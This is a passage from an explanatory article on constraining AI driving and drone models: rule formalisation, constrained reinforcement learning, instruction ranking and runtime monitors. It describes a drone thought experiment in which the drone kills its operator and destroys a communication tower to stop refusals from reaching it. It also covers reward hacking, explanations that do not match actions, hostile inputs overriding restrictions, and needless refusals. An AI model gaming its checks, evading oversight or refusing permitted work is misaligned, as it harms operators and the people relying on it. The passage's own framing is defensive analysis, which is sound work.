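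A gap below 40.4 metres does not by itself break the RSS rule, since another driver may have just cut in. The rear car complies if it accelerates by no more than $a_{\text{accel}}$ during the response time and then brakes by at least $a_{\text{gentle}}$ until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, that no collisions occur along the lane. The proof no longer applies if the rear car cannot manage even gentle braking, as may happen on ice.

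### Ranking rules that conflict

Many systems divide their rules into hard limits, which no plan may break, and preferences, which the planner can trade against one another. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone planner built this way. If no path satisfies every requirement, the software finds a minimal set of requirements that conflict. A language model then chooses whether to relax the timing or the spatial requirement, and an optimiser calculates by how much. The software never lets the model relax a no-fly zone or an obstacle rule. If a dispatcher asks for delivery in five minutes and closed airspace makes this impossible, the parcel should arrive late.

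The division no longer works when a vehicle cannot keep all its hard limits. A planner that uses only hard limits would then return no plan, even though the car is still moving. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method from the self-driving company nuTonomy that treats no outcome as infeasible, so the planner can always pick the least bad one. Each rule is a function $r(x)$ that measures how badly an outcome $x$ violates it, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the paper recommends multiplying the time spent above the limit by the excess speed. If the penalty were one for any violation, slowing a car that was already speeding would not reduce it. A robustness score can also serve as such a function if the engineer counts only its negative part, which would give the flight past the school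 a violation of 2.

A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority, in which some rules may be equal in rank or unranked relative to each other. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more, there is a higher-ranking rule that $x$ violates less:

$$x \lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some } r' > r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

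Suppose an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop, and the other lane is empty but lies across a double solid line. The car must break either the rule against collisions or the rule against crossing the line. The collision rule ranks higher, so the planner swerves.

The more common alternative is to add up weighted penalties. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that this amounts to giving all the rules equal rank, so a large enough gain in comfort or speed can outweigh a small increase in harm. A strict ranking prevents this, but it can justify any detour for one more centimetre of clearance. Censi and colleagues avoid this problem in one experiment by penalising clearance only below a threshold, so that once the car is far enough from a parked vehicle, the lower-ranked rules determine what it does.

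The order of the rules can change who gets hurt. In another of their experiments, a car is travelling at 9.5 metres a second when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it cannot avoid a collision. When the planner treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down before impact. When the planner puts avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ahead of avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is driving the wrong way, at a higher speed but without being to blame. A company has an obvious interest in avoiding blame, which is a good reason for someone else to decide how the rules are ranked.

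Censi and colleagues likewise conclude that regulation, after public debate, should set the priorities about safety and liability, and that engineers should decide only the rest. Their production code had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups, down to rules such as not scaring farm animals. The ranking may also have to change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which making progress can outrank the rule against driving into oncoming traffic. Some authorities may reject any ranking that permits certain violations, and Sweden has objected to a driving system that can exceed speed limits.

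### Rules that resist formalisation

Exceptions are often easy to write and hard to measure. The rule about solid lines could become

$$G\,(\text{crossing} \rightarrow \text{blocked} \wedge \text{oncoming lane clear}),$$

which allows the car to cross only when something blocks its lane and nobody is coming. A computer can evaluate this as soon as it knows whether the lane is blocked. However, a parked van blocks a lane and a van waiting at a red light does not, although both are stationary. The Wayve car that stopped behind a parked vehicle in Whitehall had trouble with exactly this distinction. The formula would not have helped, because the error lay in the value of "blocked". Adding hazard lights, an absent driver or a minimum waiting time to the definition improves it, but each addition brings exceptions of its own.

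No single quantity measures how well a robotaxi follows the instruction "drive courteously." An engineer could replace it with a rule that the robotaxi must never make another driver brake, but in dense traffic a car with this rule might never change lanes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a similar reading of "careful" because the car would block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Censi and colleagues suggest learning some lower-priority rules, such as how much room to leave beside an obstacle, from local driving data while keeping the higher-priority safety rules fixed. The learned rules would reflect local habits, including bad ones, and would cover only the parts of courtesy that somebody thought to record.

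The hardest rules to write are those for hazards that nobody listed in advance. None of the nine situations for SimLingo is specific to a burning vehicle or a fallen power line. General rules help a little. The fifth rule of RSS requires a car to avoid an accident with any obstacle if it can do so without causing another accident. But the software still has to recognise that a power line is dangerous to drive over, and a formula cannot refer to this danger if no sensor reading or label in the system represents it. An engineer can instead require the car to slow down and fall back whenever it cannot classify something in its path. This covers more cases, but the car will also stop for some harmless objects, such as plastic bags.

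### Goals that invite unwanted solutions

A badly specified goal can have an optimal solution that its author would never accept. The best-known example involving a drone is a thought experiment, although many people first heard it as the result of a test. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023. In the scenario, a drone had to find and destroy missile sites, with a person giving the final permission. As PolitiFact relates, training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower used to send the refusals.

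None of this happened, so the story is not evidence of how any real system behaves. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, the society later said that Hamilton had misspoken and that the idea came from outside the military. Hamilton said the Air Force had never run such an experiment but, according to Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, still called the outcome plausible.

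The reasoning in the story can still be checked. If the score counts destroyed sites and a refusal prevents a strike, then anything that stops refusals from arriving raises the score. A penalty for killing the operator removes one way of doing this and leaves the others. The flaw is that the drone may fire unless it hears "no". A better constraint is

$$G\,(\text{fire} \rightarrow \text{approval received}),$$

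under which destroying the tower gains nothing, because without a link there can be no approval. The constraint would not stop a system from obtaining approval by misreporting what it sees, so the quality of the report needs a rule of its own.

The delivery drone has the same problem. Its fourth constraint concerns people standing under the parcel, and an engineer might write it as "lower the parcel only if the camera detects nobody". A camera pointed at the sky also detects nobody, so if training rewards completed deliveries, the drone could learn to satisfy the rule by tilting its camera away. The rule should also require the camera to have an unobstructed view of the whole drop area.

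### Translating rules with language models

Most dispatchers and many engineers do not know how to write temporal logic. Researchers have formalised parts of the German traffic code and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic by hand (*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, 2025), but every operator also has its own rules. Language models could do much of the work of translating rules into temporal logic. TR2MTL, an early attempt to do this for traffic rules, reached 72.91% accuracy with GPT-4 (*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement*, 2025).

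Newer models do better on some tasks. Schön and colleagues tested translators on 678 instructions for a robot that visits numbered places, 1,992 sentences whose formulas had shapes absent from the training data, and 599 commands for a mine rover. They counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula.

| Translator | Numbered places | New formula shapes | Mine rover |
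|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Classifier by Schön and colleagues | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best small language model, fine-tuned | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |

The classifier picks answers to set questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place, rather than generating text. Ordinary software then assembles the formula from the answers. Every formula is well formed, but a fifth were wrong on the first test and a third on the second. For the simpler kinds of instruction, the classifier takes about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a computer small enough for a drone to carry, whereas the two large models run in data centres.

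Ping and colleagues report an even higher figure for STL. A model with only 0.5 billion parameters matched the reference formula in 45.2% of cases when they only prompted it and in 98.0% after they trained it for the task. Their measure is strict, but the 4,000 test sentences came from the same dataset as the training sentences. The drop in the third column of the table suggests that accuracy would be lower for kinds of rules that were not in the model's training data.

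These tests also leave out the hardest part of translating "stay clear of the school". Schön and colleagues gave each translator the list of places and conditions it could use, so no model had to work out which outline on the map was the school. No translator could recover the 30 metres from the sentence either, because that distance comes from the hazard analysis.

A wrong translation can look entirely reasonable. Take the instruction "don't lower the parcel until the area is clear". A literal translation is

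$$\neg\,\text{lower}\ \ U\ \ \text{clear},$$

where $U$ means "until". If the area is clear at second 5, a child walks into it at second 8 and the drone lowers the parcel at second 10, this formula is satisfied, because it demands nothing after the first clear moment. The intended rule is $G\,(\text{lower} \rightarrow \text{clear})$, which the same flight violates. An engineer can catch such errors by running each formula on a few invented flights for which the right verdict is obvious. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, warns that subtle flaws in a model's translation could undermine the very guarantees that a runtime monitor should provide, and argues that nobody should accept one without formal validation.

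This kind of review is practical for the drone's four standing constraints, which rarely change, but much less so for daily orders. At the 97.2% accuracy that Claude Opus 5.5 reached on the mine rover, 200 orders a day would produce five or six wrong formulas. The operator should therefore store the standing constraints where no order can alter them, and use automatic translation only for the task, such as the address and the deadline. A wrong formula could then send a parcel to the wrong street, but it could not change the limit at the school fence.

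## Training the model to keep the constraints

A separate component can check many constraints while the vehicle moves, but it cannot make a bad model useful. If it rejects every route the model proposes, a delivery drone never delivers a parcel. Training also has to cover constraints that depend on judgement, such as giving way to someone about to step onto a crossing. Developers can train a model to imitate good driving or flying, reward good outcomes and penalise violations, limit the violations allowed, or train it on written principles. Most developers combine several of these methods.

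### Imitation

A VLA usually learns by imitation first. The developer collects recordings of what the cameras showed, what the instruction was and what the human driver did. Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded actions more probable. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write the objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)\right],$$

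where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded action $a_t$ after the observations $o$ up to that moment and the instruction $l$. Training minimises this quantity.

No term in the formula refers to a constraint, so a robotaxi learns to respect the speed limit only as far as the recorded drivers did. The developer can delete the recordings of speeding drivers, but careful drivers rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it.

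Li and colleagues also warn that errors compound over a long series of actions. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and every mistake takes the car into a situation that the recordings don't cover. In the worst case it never recovers, and over $T$ steps the expected number of steps off course is about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}.$$

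If a model makes one mistake in every 10,000 steps and takes ten steps a second, it makes 0.06 mistakes on average in a one-minute drive. Because the car may not recover from a mistake, it could spend an average of up to 18 steps off course, and up to four times as many in a drive twice as long. Most cars do better because lane markings and other traffic help the model correct itself. Developers can also train the model on recordings in which an expert corrects its mistakes.

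Some failures of imitation training occur even when the model already has the relevant information. *Act on What You See*, a paper on robots that move among pedestrians, finds that pretrained VLAs already distinguish people from objects internally and carry signals of future collisions. Imitation training doesn't turn these signals into suitable actions, so the robot may detect a pedestrian and still not slow down.

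### Rewards and fixed penalties

In reinforcement learning, the model acts, usually in a simulator, and training makes the actions that led to a high score more likely. The simplest way to include a constraint is to subtract a fixed penalty from the score for each violation.

Suppose a drone gets 1 point for completing a delivery and another 0.1 for the time saved by a shortcut past the hospital's helicopter pad. On one shortcut flight in 50, a gust pushes the drone into the closed airspace. If the penalty for entering it is 4 points, the average penalty per shortcut is 0.08 points, so training favours the shortcut. If the penalty is 6, the average is 0.12, and training favours the detour. A penalty of 1,000 might teach the drone to stay on the ground. The right penalty depends on the wind, the routes and how well the model already flies, so the engineer would have to keep guessing new values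 as training goes on.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the engineer choose the acceptable amount of violation instead of the penalty. Let $r_t$ be the reward and $c_t$ the cost at each step, where the cost is positive if the model violates a constraint and otherwise zero. Training looks for the policy $\pi$, the model's way of choosing actions, that solves

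$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le b, \qquad J_r = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],\quad J_c = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

The policy should earn as much reward as possible on average while its average cost per mission stays at or below the budget $b$. To enforce the budget, the software trains the model on the combined score $J_r - \lambda\,(J_c - b)$ and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ after each round:

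$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi_k) - b)\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a penalty that adjusts automatically to the violation rate. If the budget is 0.01 violations per mission, the drone averages 0.05 and the step size $\alpha$ is 10, then $\lambda$ rises by 0.4. If the average later falls to 0.004, $\lambda$ drops by 0.06 and the drone can take slightly riskier routes. Each constraint can have its own budget and multiplier, so keeping to the height limit does not offset violations at the hospital.

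The budget applies only to the average. An operator that flies 1,000 missions a day with a budget of 0.01 violations per mission can expect

$$0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$$

violations a day from a model that meets its target perfectly. The average also leaves open where they happen. The drone could violate the airspace on every one of ten daily deliveries to the street beside the hospital and on none of the other 990. A separate budget for that street would prevent this, but only if somebody thought of it.

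Costs are never negative, so an average cost of zero would mean no violations at all. But with a budget of zero, the multiplier could never fall, because $J_c - 0$ is never negative. Each violation in the simulator would therefore make the model permanently more cautious. Training also estimates the average from a limited number of simulated flights, so a measured zero doesn't show that the true average is zero.

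### SafeVLA

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to an indoor robot with an arm and two cameras. Training started from SPOC, a model that had learned household tasks by imitation, and continued in simulated houses. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. It incurred a cost of 1 for each step in which it moved an object too far, 2 if it moved several, and 1 for hitting something that could damage the robot.

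Their original goal was zero cost on every run. Reinforcement learning could not solve that problem directly, so they limited the average cost instead. They set the limit as a percentage of the cost of FLaRe, a version trained only to complete tasks. The table shows the results for finding an object in 200 houses that the robot had not seen in training.

| Training | Runs that succeeded | Average cost per run |
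|---|---|---|
| Task only (FLaRe) | 82.2% | 12.36 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 75.0% | 4.76 |
| Budget of 50% | 86.8% | 5.91 |
| Budget of 20% | 86.5% | 1.85 |
| Budget of 10% | 82.2% | 1.16 |

The model kept within all three budgets, and even under the strictest it was as successful as FLaRe. The fixed penalty did worse than the 20% budget on both measures, and on the pick-up task it led to more robot collisions than no penalty. Zhang and colleagues tested only one penalty value, though, so a better-chosen one might have come closer. Across all the tasks, they report 83.58% less cost than FLaRe and 3.85% more success.

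This is good evidence that a multiplier can enforce a budget, but much weaker evidence of safety, because the strictest budget still left more than one unit of cost per run, roughly one displaced object or collision. Cluttered houses are harder to move through than most streets, but no robotaxi company could accept a rate close to that.

The *SafeVLA* project page also reports an average cost of 2.20, against 71.68 for FLaRe, in situations where the robot could hardly complete its task. A vehicle that can't finish its trip should fail in this harmless way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cost of a run no longer depends on whether the robot succeeds, but the evidence for this is weaker. They treat a correlation of −0.18 (p = 0.014) as no correlation because they chose a 1% significance threshold. At the more common 5% threshold, it would count as significant, though it is still weaker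 than FLaRe's −0.39.

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests SafeVLA's models further, points out that a run may also have a low cost because it ended before the robot reached its goal. The paper therefore reports cost together with task completion and the length of the run.

### Recognising when it is too late

A violation often becomes unavoidable before it happens. A robotaxi travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². If a pedestrian is 12 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car can no longer prevent a collision.

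Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, build this into training. They use a safety margin $\ell(s)$ that works like the robustness score of a distance rule, so it is positive in a safe situation $s$ and negative during a violation. Leaving out a discount for later moments, the value of a situation is

$$V(s) = \max_\pi\, \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t),$$

the worst margin that the car will experience if it acts as well as possible from now on. For the pedestrian at 12 metres, $\ell$ is still positive but $V$ is already negative.

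A second network, the critic, learns to estimate how safe each action is in this sense. Training improves only the task reward when the critic rates the model's action as safe, and only the action's safety when it doesn't. The critic needs a margin for every camera frame, so a separate vision-language model scores the frames on fixed questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it.

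Tayal and Nambi compared their method with SafeVLA's in five environments and counted a run as successful only if the robot reached its goal without a violation. Success rose from 22–59% to 32–68%, depending on the environment. They report an average cost reduction of 57%, but the reduction calculated from their main results table is only 47%. They also write that the cost was zero in one environment, where the table lists 1.3. Counting it as zero would explain the difference.

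The switch between the two objectives seems to matter. Using the same critic as an ordinary penalty instead lowered success on a simulated wheeled robot from 54% to 33% and raised cost from 6.9 to 7.8. Another variant replaced the detailed scores with a plain collision signal, which lowered the cost on that robot to 2.8 but also lowered success to 31%, so the trade-off between caution and usefulness remains.

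All these methods need many violations to learn from, and collecting them with a real drone over a town would be dangerous. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains a VLA inside a learned video model, which predicts what the cameras would show after each action and estimates the penalty from that prediction. This could prevent a lot of hardware damage, but if the predicted video omits a power line, the VLA receives no penalty for flying through it.

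The SafeVLA, ShieldVLA and SafeDojo experiments are about robots and, in one case, a simplified simulated car. They show that the training methods work in principle, but do not establish how often a trained robotaxi or delivery drone would break its constraints.

### Written principles

Some constraints are easier to explain than to score. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model criticise and revise its own answers against a list of written principles, then trained it on the revisions. A drone developer could do the same with mission plans. The model would write thousands of plans, check each against principles such as "don't fly over a crowd if there is another way", and rewrite those that broke them. The developer would then train the model on the revised plans.

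Google DeepMind put its first robot constitution in the prompt and did not change the model's parameters. Its *AutoRT* system (2024) used a language model to propose tasks for robots in office buildings. The constitution included a version of Asimov's first law, that a robot may not injure a human being, and ruled out tasks that involved people, animals or sharp objects. The robots completed 77,000 trials in seven months. They also stopped automatically when the force on a joint became too high, and a supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight, so the constitution's contribution to their safety record is unknown.

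DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model recognises undesirable actions. Sermanet and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built it from images of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. They also had models write constitutions from such examples and amend the rules to handle exceptions. With the best generated constitution, the model agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, more than with human-written constitutions or with none. It still got about one case in six wrong, and judging a described situation is easier than steering through it. A later DeepMind paper, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), did train models to reason about written constraints for a particular robot, and reports that the models satisfied the constraints more often.

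Ordinary code can enforce the drone's height limit exactly, so principles are a poor way to express it. They are more useful for cases that no list covers, such as a funeral in the garden next to the delivery address.

### Explanations that match the action

Developers can also train a VLA on the reasons it writes down, provided that those reasons match its trajectory. The two can conflict, for example if a robotaxi writes "yield to the cyclist" and then accelerates.

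NVIDIA addressed this in *Alpamayo-R1*, starting with the training data. Many explanations in earlier datasets were vague advice to be cautious, or named superficial causes such as sunny weather. Some referred to events later in the clip, which the driver could not have known about. NVIDIA's own dataset links each driving decision to evidence visible beforehand. After supervised training on these examples, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning. Software translated each generated trajectory into simple manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left, and rewarded the model if they matched the decision in its text.

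NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved this consistency by 37%. The figure is relative, and consistency can't exceed 100%, so if it is a share of cases, the starting share was at most

$$\frac{100\%}{1.37} \approx 73\%.$$

So before this training, the explanation and the action disagreed in at least about a quarter of cases. If they agreed in 60% of cases beforehand, they agreed in 82% afterward and would still disagree in almost one in five. In simulation, the full system also left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters, but these figures don't isolate the effect of consistency.

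Even when a model's explanation matches its action, the stated reason may not have caused the action. A car that outputs "braking for the cyclist" and brakes may have reacted to the brake lights of the van in front, so the explanation could mislead anyone who reads it after a crash. Developers can test this by removing the cyclist from the image and checking whether both the text and the trajectory change. An explanation that matches the action can also justify a bad decision, for example "the junction is empty, so continue through the red light".

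### Whose instructions count

A robotaxi receives instructions from the operating company, its passenger and sometimes a police officer, and its cameras also pick up text on signs and T-shirts. The model needs a rule for which of these to follow when they conflict. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train a language model to rank a developer's instructions above a user's, and both above text from websites and tools. From the training examples, the model learns to follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflict.

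The robotaxi's model should rank the operator's standing constraints above anything a passenger says. It has to rank a police officer above a traffic light, because officers sometimes wave cars through on red, but it must then distinguish an officer from somebody in a yellow jacket. It should also consider an instruction's effect as well as its source, since anyone could reasonably ask the car to slow down but hardly anyone should be able to make it go faster. The drone's model should treat a customer's delivery note as information about the address and never as a command.

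Renz and colleagues (2025) developed SimLingo, the simulated driver for which Yu and colleagues wrote their safety-case templates, and trained it to reject dangerous instructions. An ordinary driving recording contains only one action for each scene, so a model can often predict the action from the images and ignore the words. Renz and colleagues therefore generated alternative paths for the same scene, such as driving faster, changing lane or heading for an obstacle, and wrote a matching instruction for each. In one mode, the model learned to follow every instruction, including the dangerous ones, and in the other it learned to reject the dangerous ones and continue driving normally.

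Training on the same scene with different instructions helps by forcing the model to pay attention to the language. But the model learns to reject only the kinds of danger that the developers generated, so it might not reject a request to stop on a level crossing. A setting in the model's input also selects the mode. An integrator must prevent passengers from changing that setting, because hostile inputs can lead such models to ignore their restrictions, as Li and colleagues document.

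### Missed dangers and needless refusals

A model can reject every dangerous instruction by rejecting every instruction. To set a sensible threshold, let $p$ be the probability that an instruction is dangerous, $C_d$ the cost of following a dangerous one and $C_r$ the cost of refusing a safe one. Refusing is better when $p\,C_d > (1-p)\,C_r$, which means

$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_d}.$$

If following a dangerous instruction is 999 times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should refuse whenever the probability of danger exceeds 0.1%.

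A threshold that low can make most refusals needless. Suppose one order in 1,000 is dangerous, and the model refuses 95% of the dangerous orders and 2% of the safe ones. With 200 orders a day, the dispatcher sees about four needless refusals daily and one justified refusal about every five days. After a few weeks, the dispatcher will probably override them all. A model that asks a question or proposes another landing place would waste less of the dispatcher's attention. Refusing can also be dangerous, for example if a robotaxi won't reverse to let a fire engine through.

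The trade-off between safety and performance on ordinary tasks appeared in early tests of drone control. In *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models*, Tang, Chen and Ho (2024) asked language models to write drone code in response to more than 400 instructions. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 93.75% on ordinary flying tasks but only 12.5% on recognising and avoiding dangerous requests. CodeLlama avoided collisions in 99.12% of cases but was much worse at the ordinary tasks. Adding a few safety examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score on dangerous requests to 87.2%.

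All these models are obsolete, so their scores no longer matter much. The more durable finding is that, even after prompting, the models tended to miss dangers that involved no bad intention. For example, one instruction was to take off, fly above the car and land. It doesn't sound hostile, but a drone that follows it literally will land on the car. To catch this, a model has to work out where the drone will end up, which is a different skill from recognizing a request to hit somebody. ASIMOV's injury reports test something closer to this skill, since most accidents at home don't begin with a malicious order either.

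### Why good average behaviour is not a guarantee

Training controls the average over the situations in the training data. Under distribution shift, the average in use can be quite different. Suppose a drone meets its budget of 0.01 violations per mission in familiar conditions, but 2% of its missions take place in unfamiliar ones, where it violates a constraint half the time. Its overall rate is then

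$$0.98 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.5 \approx 0.02,$$

twice the budget and about 20 violations a day.

SafeVLA's robot became less safe when Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in the test houses. On the combined task of finding and picking up an object, the cost of collisions that could damage the robot rose from 7.93 to 14.5 per run. The success rate fell only from 63.7% to 60.2%, so an operator who tracked only completed missions would have missed most of the deterioration. Changes in lighting or materials had little effect, and Zhang and colleagues describe the method as robust overall. But when Tayal and Nambi applied SafeVLA's method to their wheeled robot, its cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7 under new colours and lighting. With their own method, the cost rose from 6.9 to 10.7 under the same changes, although it fell in one household task. All these tests kept the same kinds of rooms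 and objects, so the changes were much milder than those a robotaxi would face in its first snowfall.

A second reason for caution is reward hacking, in which a model scores well through an unwanted solution, as in the Air Force thought experiment. The SafeVLA project page describes a robot that was not trained with the SafeVLA method and had to fetch a bowl. It repeatedly hit a drawer with its arm and eventually got the bowl, which counted as a success. Models can hack costs too. If a robotaxi incurs a cost for every second it spends within a metre of a pedestrian, passing at 10 metres a second incurs a fifth of the cost of passing at 2 metres a second, so it learns to speed up. The engineer would have to make the cost increase with speed.

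When a learned judge supplies the score, the trained model can also exploit the judge's mistakes. Tayal and Nambi found that vision-language models with fewer than 8 billion parameters failed to properly score rare frames, where a warning is most useful.

The third problem is forgetting, which can happen because an update changes the parameters that store what the model learned earlier. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) found that further training on harmless data could weaken a language model's refusals. Similarly, a robotaxi company that trains its model on a month of motorway driving could make the model less safe at pedestrian crossings without noticing. Developers can mix old examples into the new data to reduce forgetting, but they also have to repeat the constraint tests after every update. The same applies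 when they distil a large model into a smaller one for the car.

*VLSA* (2025) objects that such training is resource-intensive and usually allows safety to be traded against reward. Newer methods such as ShieldVLA partly answer the second objection, but Tayal and Nambi still claim only measured results because their critic is an estimate. Zhang and colleagues write that a robot in the real world will also need external protection, such as physical barriers or a filter on its actions.

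## Enforcing the constraints while the system runs

Runtime assurance limits what a vehicle can do, whatever its model proposes. In the usual design, an unverified controller proposes an action, a verified runtime monitor checks it, and a simple backup controller takes over if the action would be unsafe. On the delivery drone, the language model and the autopilot propose the flight, a small program compares the drone's position and speed with the closed airspace, and the backup brakes the drone to a hover if it is about to enter. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup but not the model, so they can replace the model without verifying the other two again.

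The US Air Force uses the same design to protect human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona in 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the unverified controller, and the system needed no information about why he had stopped flying.

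### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the design to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998. Sha brought it to aerospace in 2001 as a way of "using simplicity to control complexity". According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers and update running ones without endangering the machine. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar approach in the Boeing 777, whose complex main controller runs alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

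*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies Simplex to controllers built on large pretrained models, and emphasises that the backup need not match the model's abilities. The drone's backup does not have to deliver a parcel, so engineers can keep it simple enough to verify.

The standards organisation ASTM turned the idea into an aircraft standard, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), adds an input manager, which checks incoming sensor data, and a switch that always passes on exactly one controller's output. It also distinguishes the predefined bounds, which the aircraft must never cross, from the trigger threshold inside them, where the monitor hands control to the backup. If the aircraft crosses the predefined bounds, the assurance system has failed.

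The protection applies only where both the monitor and the backup work. If $D_M$ is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and $D_{RF}$ the set in which some backup can keep the aircraft safe, the coverage is

$$D_{RTA} = D_{RF} \cap D_M.$$

For example, if the drone's monitor works in winds of up to 15 metres a second but the backup can hold a hover only up to 10, the drone is not allowed to fly in winds above 10.

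Nagarajan and colleagues add that the monitor and backup must meet the assurance level that the model's job would otherwise require. The designer still has to do the expensive verification, but on a much smaller program. ASTM also warns designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for a well-designed model. An aviation authority decides separately whether to accept the result.

### Braking before the fence

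Suppose the drone is flying at 12 metres a second straight towards the virtual fence around the hospital's helicopter pad. It can brake at 4 m/s², its sensors, computer and motors take 0.3 seconds to respond, and its position estimate may be wrong by 2 metres. The monitor has to act at a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,t + e = \frac{12^2}{2 \times 4} + 12 \times 0.3 + 2 = 18 + 3.6 + 2 = 23.6 \text{ m}.$$

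In ASTM's terms, the fence is the predefined bound and the line 23.6 metres in front of it is the trigger threshold. The threshold should change with speed and wind. At 4 m/s the drone needs only 5.2 metres, but at full speed it needs 29.6 metres if a tailwind reduces its braking to 3 m/s².

Every second of delay would add another 12 metres, so the monitor should not wait for a language model. Li and colleagues point out that a safety check can reach the right decision too late, and Ferrando warns that querying a language model may take longer than a driving monitor has.

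A drone flying at 12 metres a second, 10 metres from the fence, can no longer avoid a violation, like the robotaxi that is too close to a pedestrian to stop. Hobbs and colleagues define the safe set as the states from which the vehicle can still keep the rules indefinitely. The monitor has to act before the drone leaves this set.

The designer also has to decide when the model gets control back. If the monitor returns control as soon as the drone has backed away to 24 metres, the model may steer it toward the fence again, and the two controllers could alternate every few seconds. A "latched" design keeps the backup in charge until a separate condition is met, such as the model producing a new route that passes the checks.

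### Control barrier functions

Switching to full braking is abrupt, which matters more in a robotaxi with passengers than in a drone. A control barrier function makes it possible to correct the command gradually. The engineer defines a safety margin $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and the filter permits only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h.$$

The margin $h$ may shrink no faster than a set fraction, $\alpha$, of its current size per second. If $h$ is the distance $d$ to the fence and the drone approaches at speed $v$, the margin changes at a rate of $-v$, so the condition becomes $v \le \alpha d$. With 10 metres left and $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second, the limit is 5 metres per second. If the model commands 8, the filter reduces it to 5. With 5 metres left, the limit is 2.5. If the drone keeps flying at the limit, the remaining distance after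 $t$ seconds is $10\,e^{-0.5t}$ metres, which never reaches zero.

The filter looks for the permitted command $u$ that is closest to the model's command $u_{\text{des}}$:

$$\min_u\ \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h.$$

If the model commands 8 metres a second towards the fence and 3 along it, the filter changes only the speed towards the fence, so the drone keeps flying along the fence instead of stopping.

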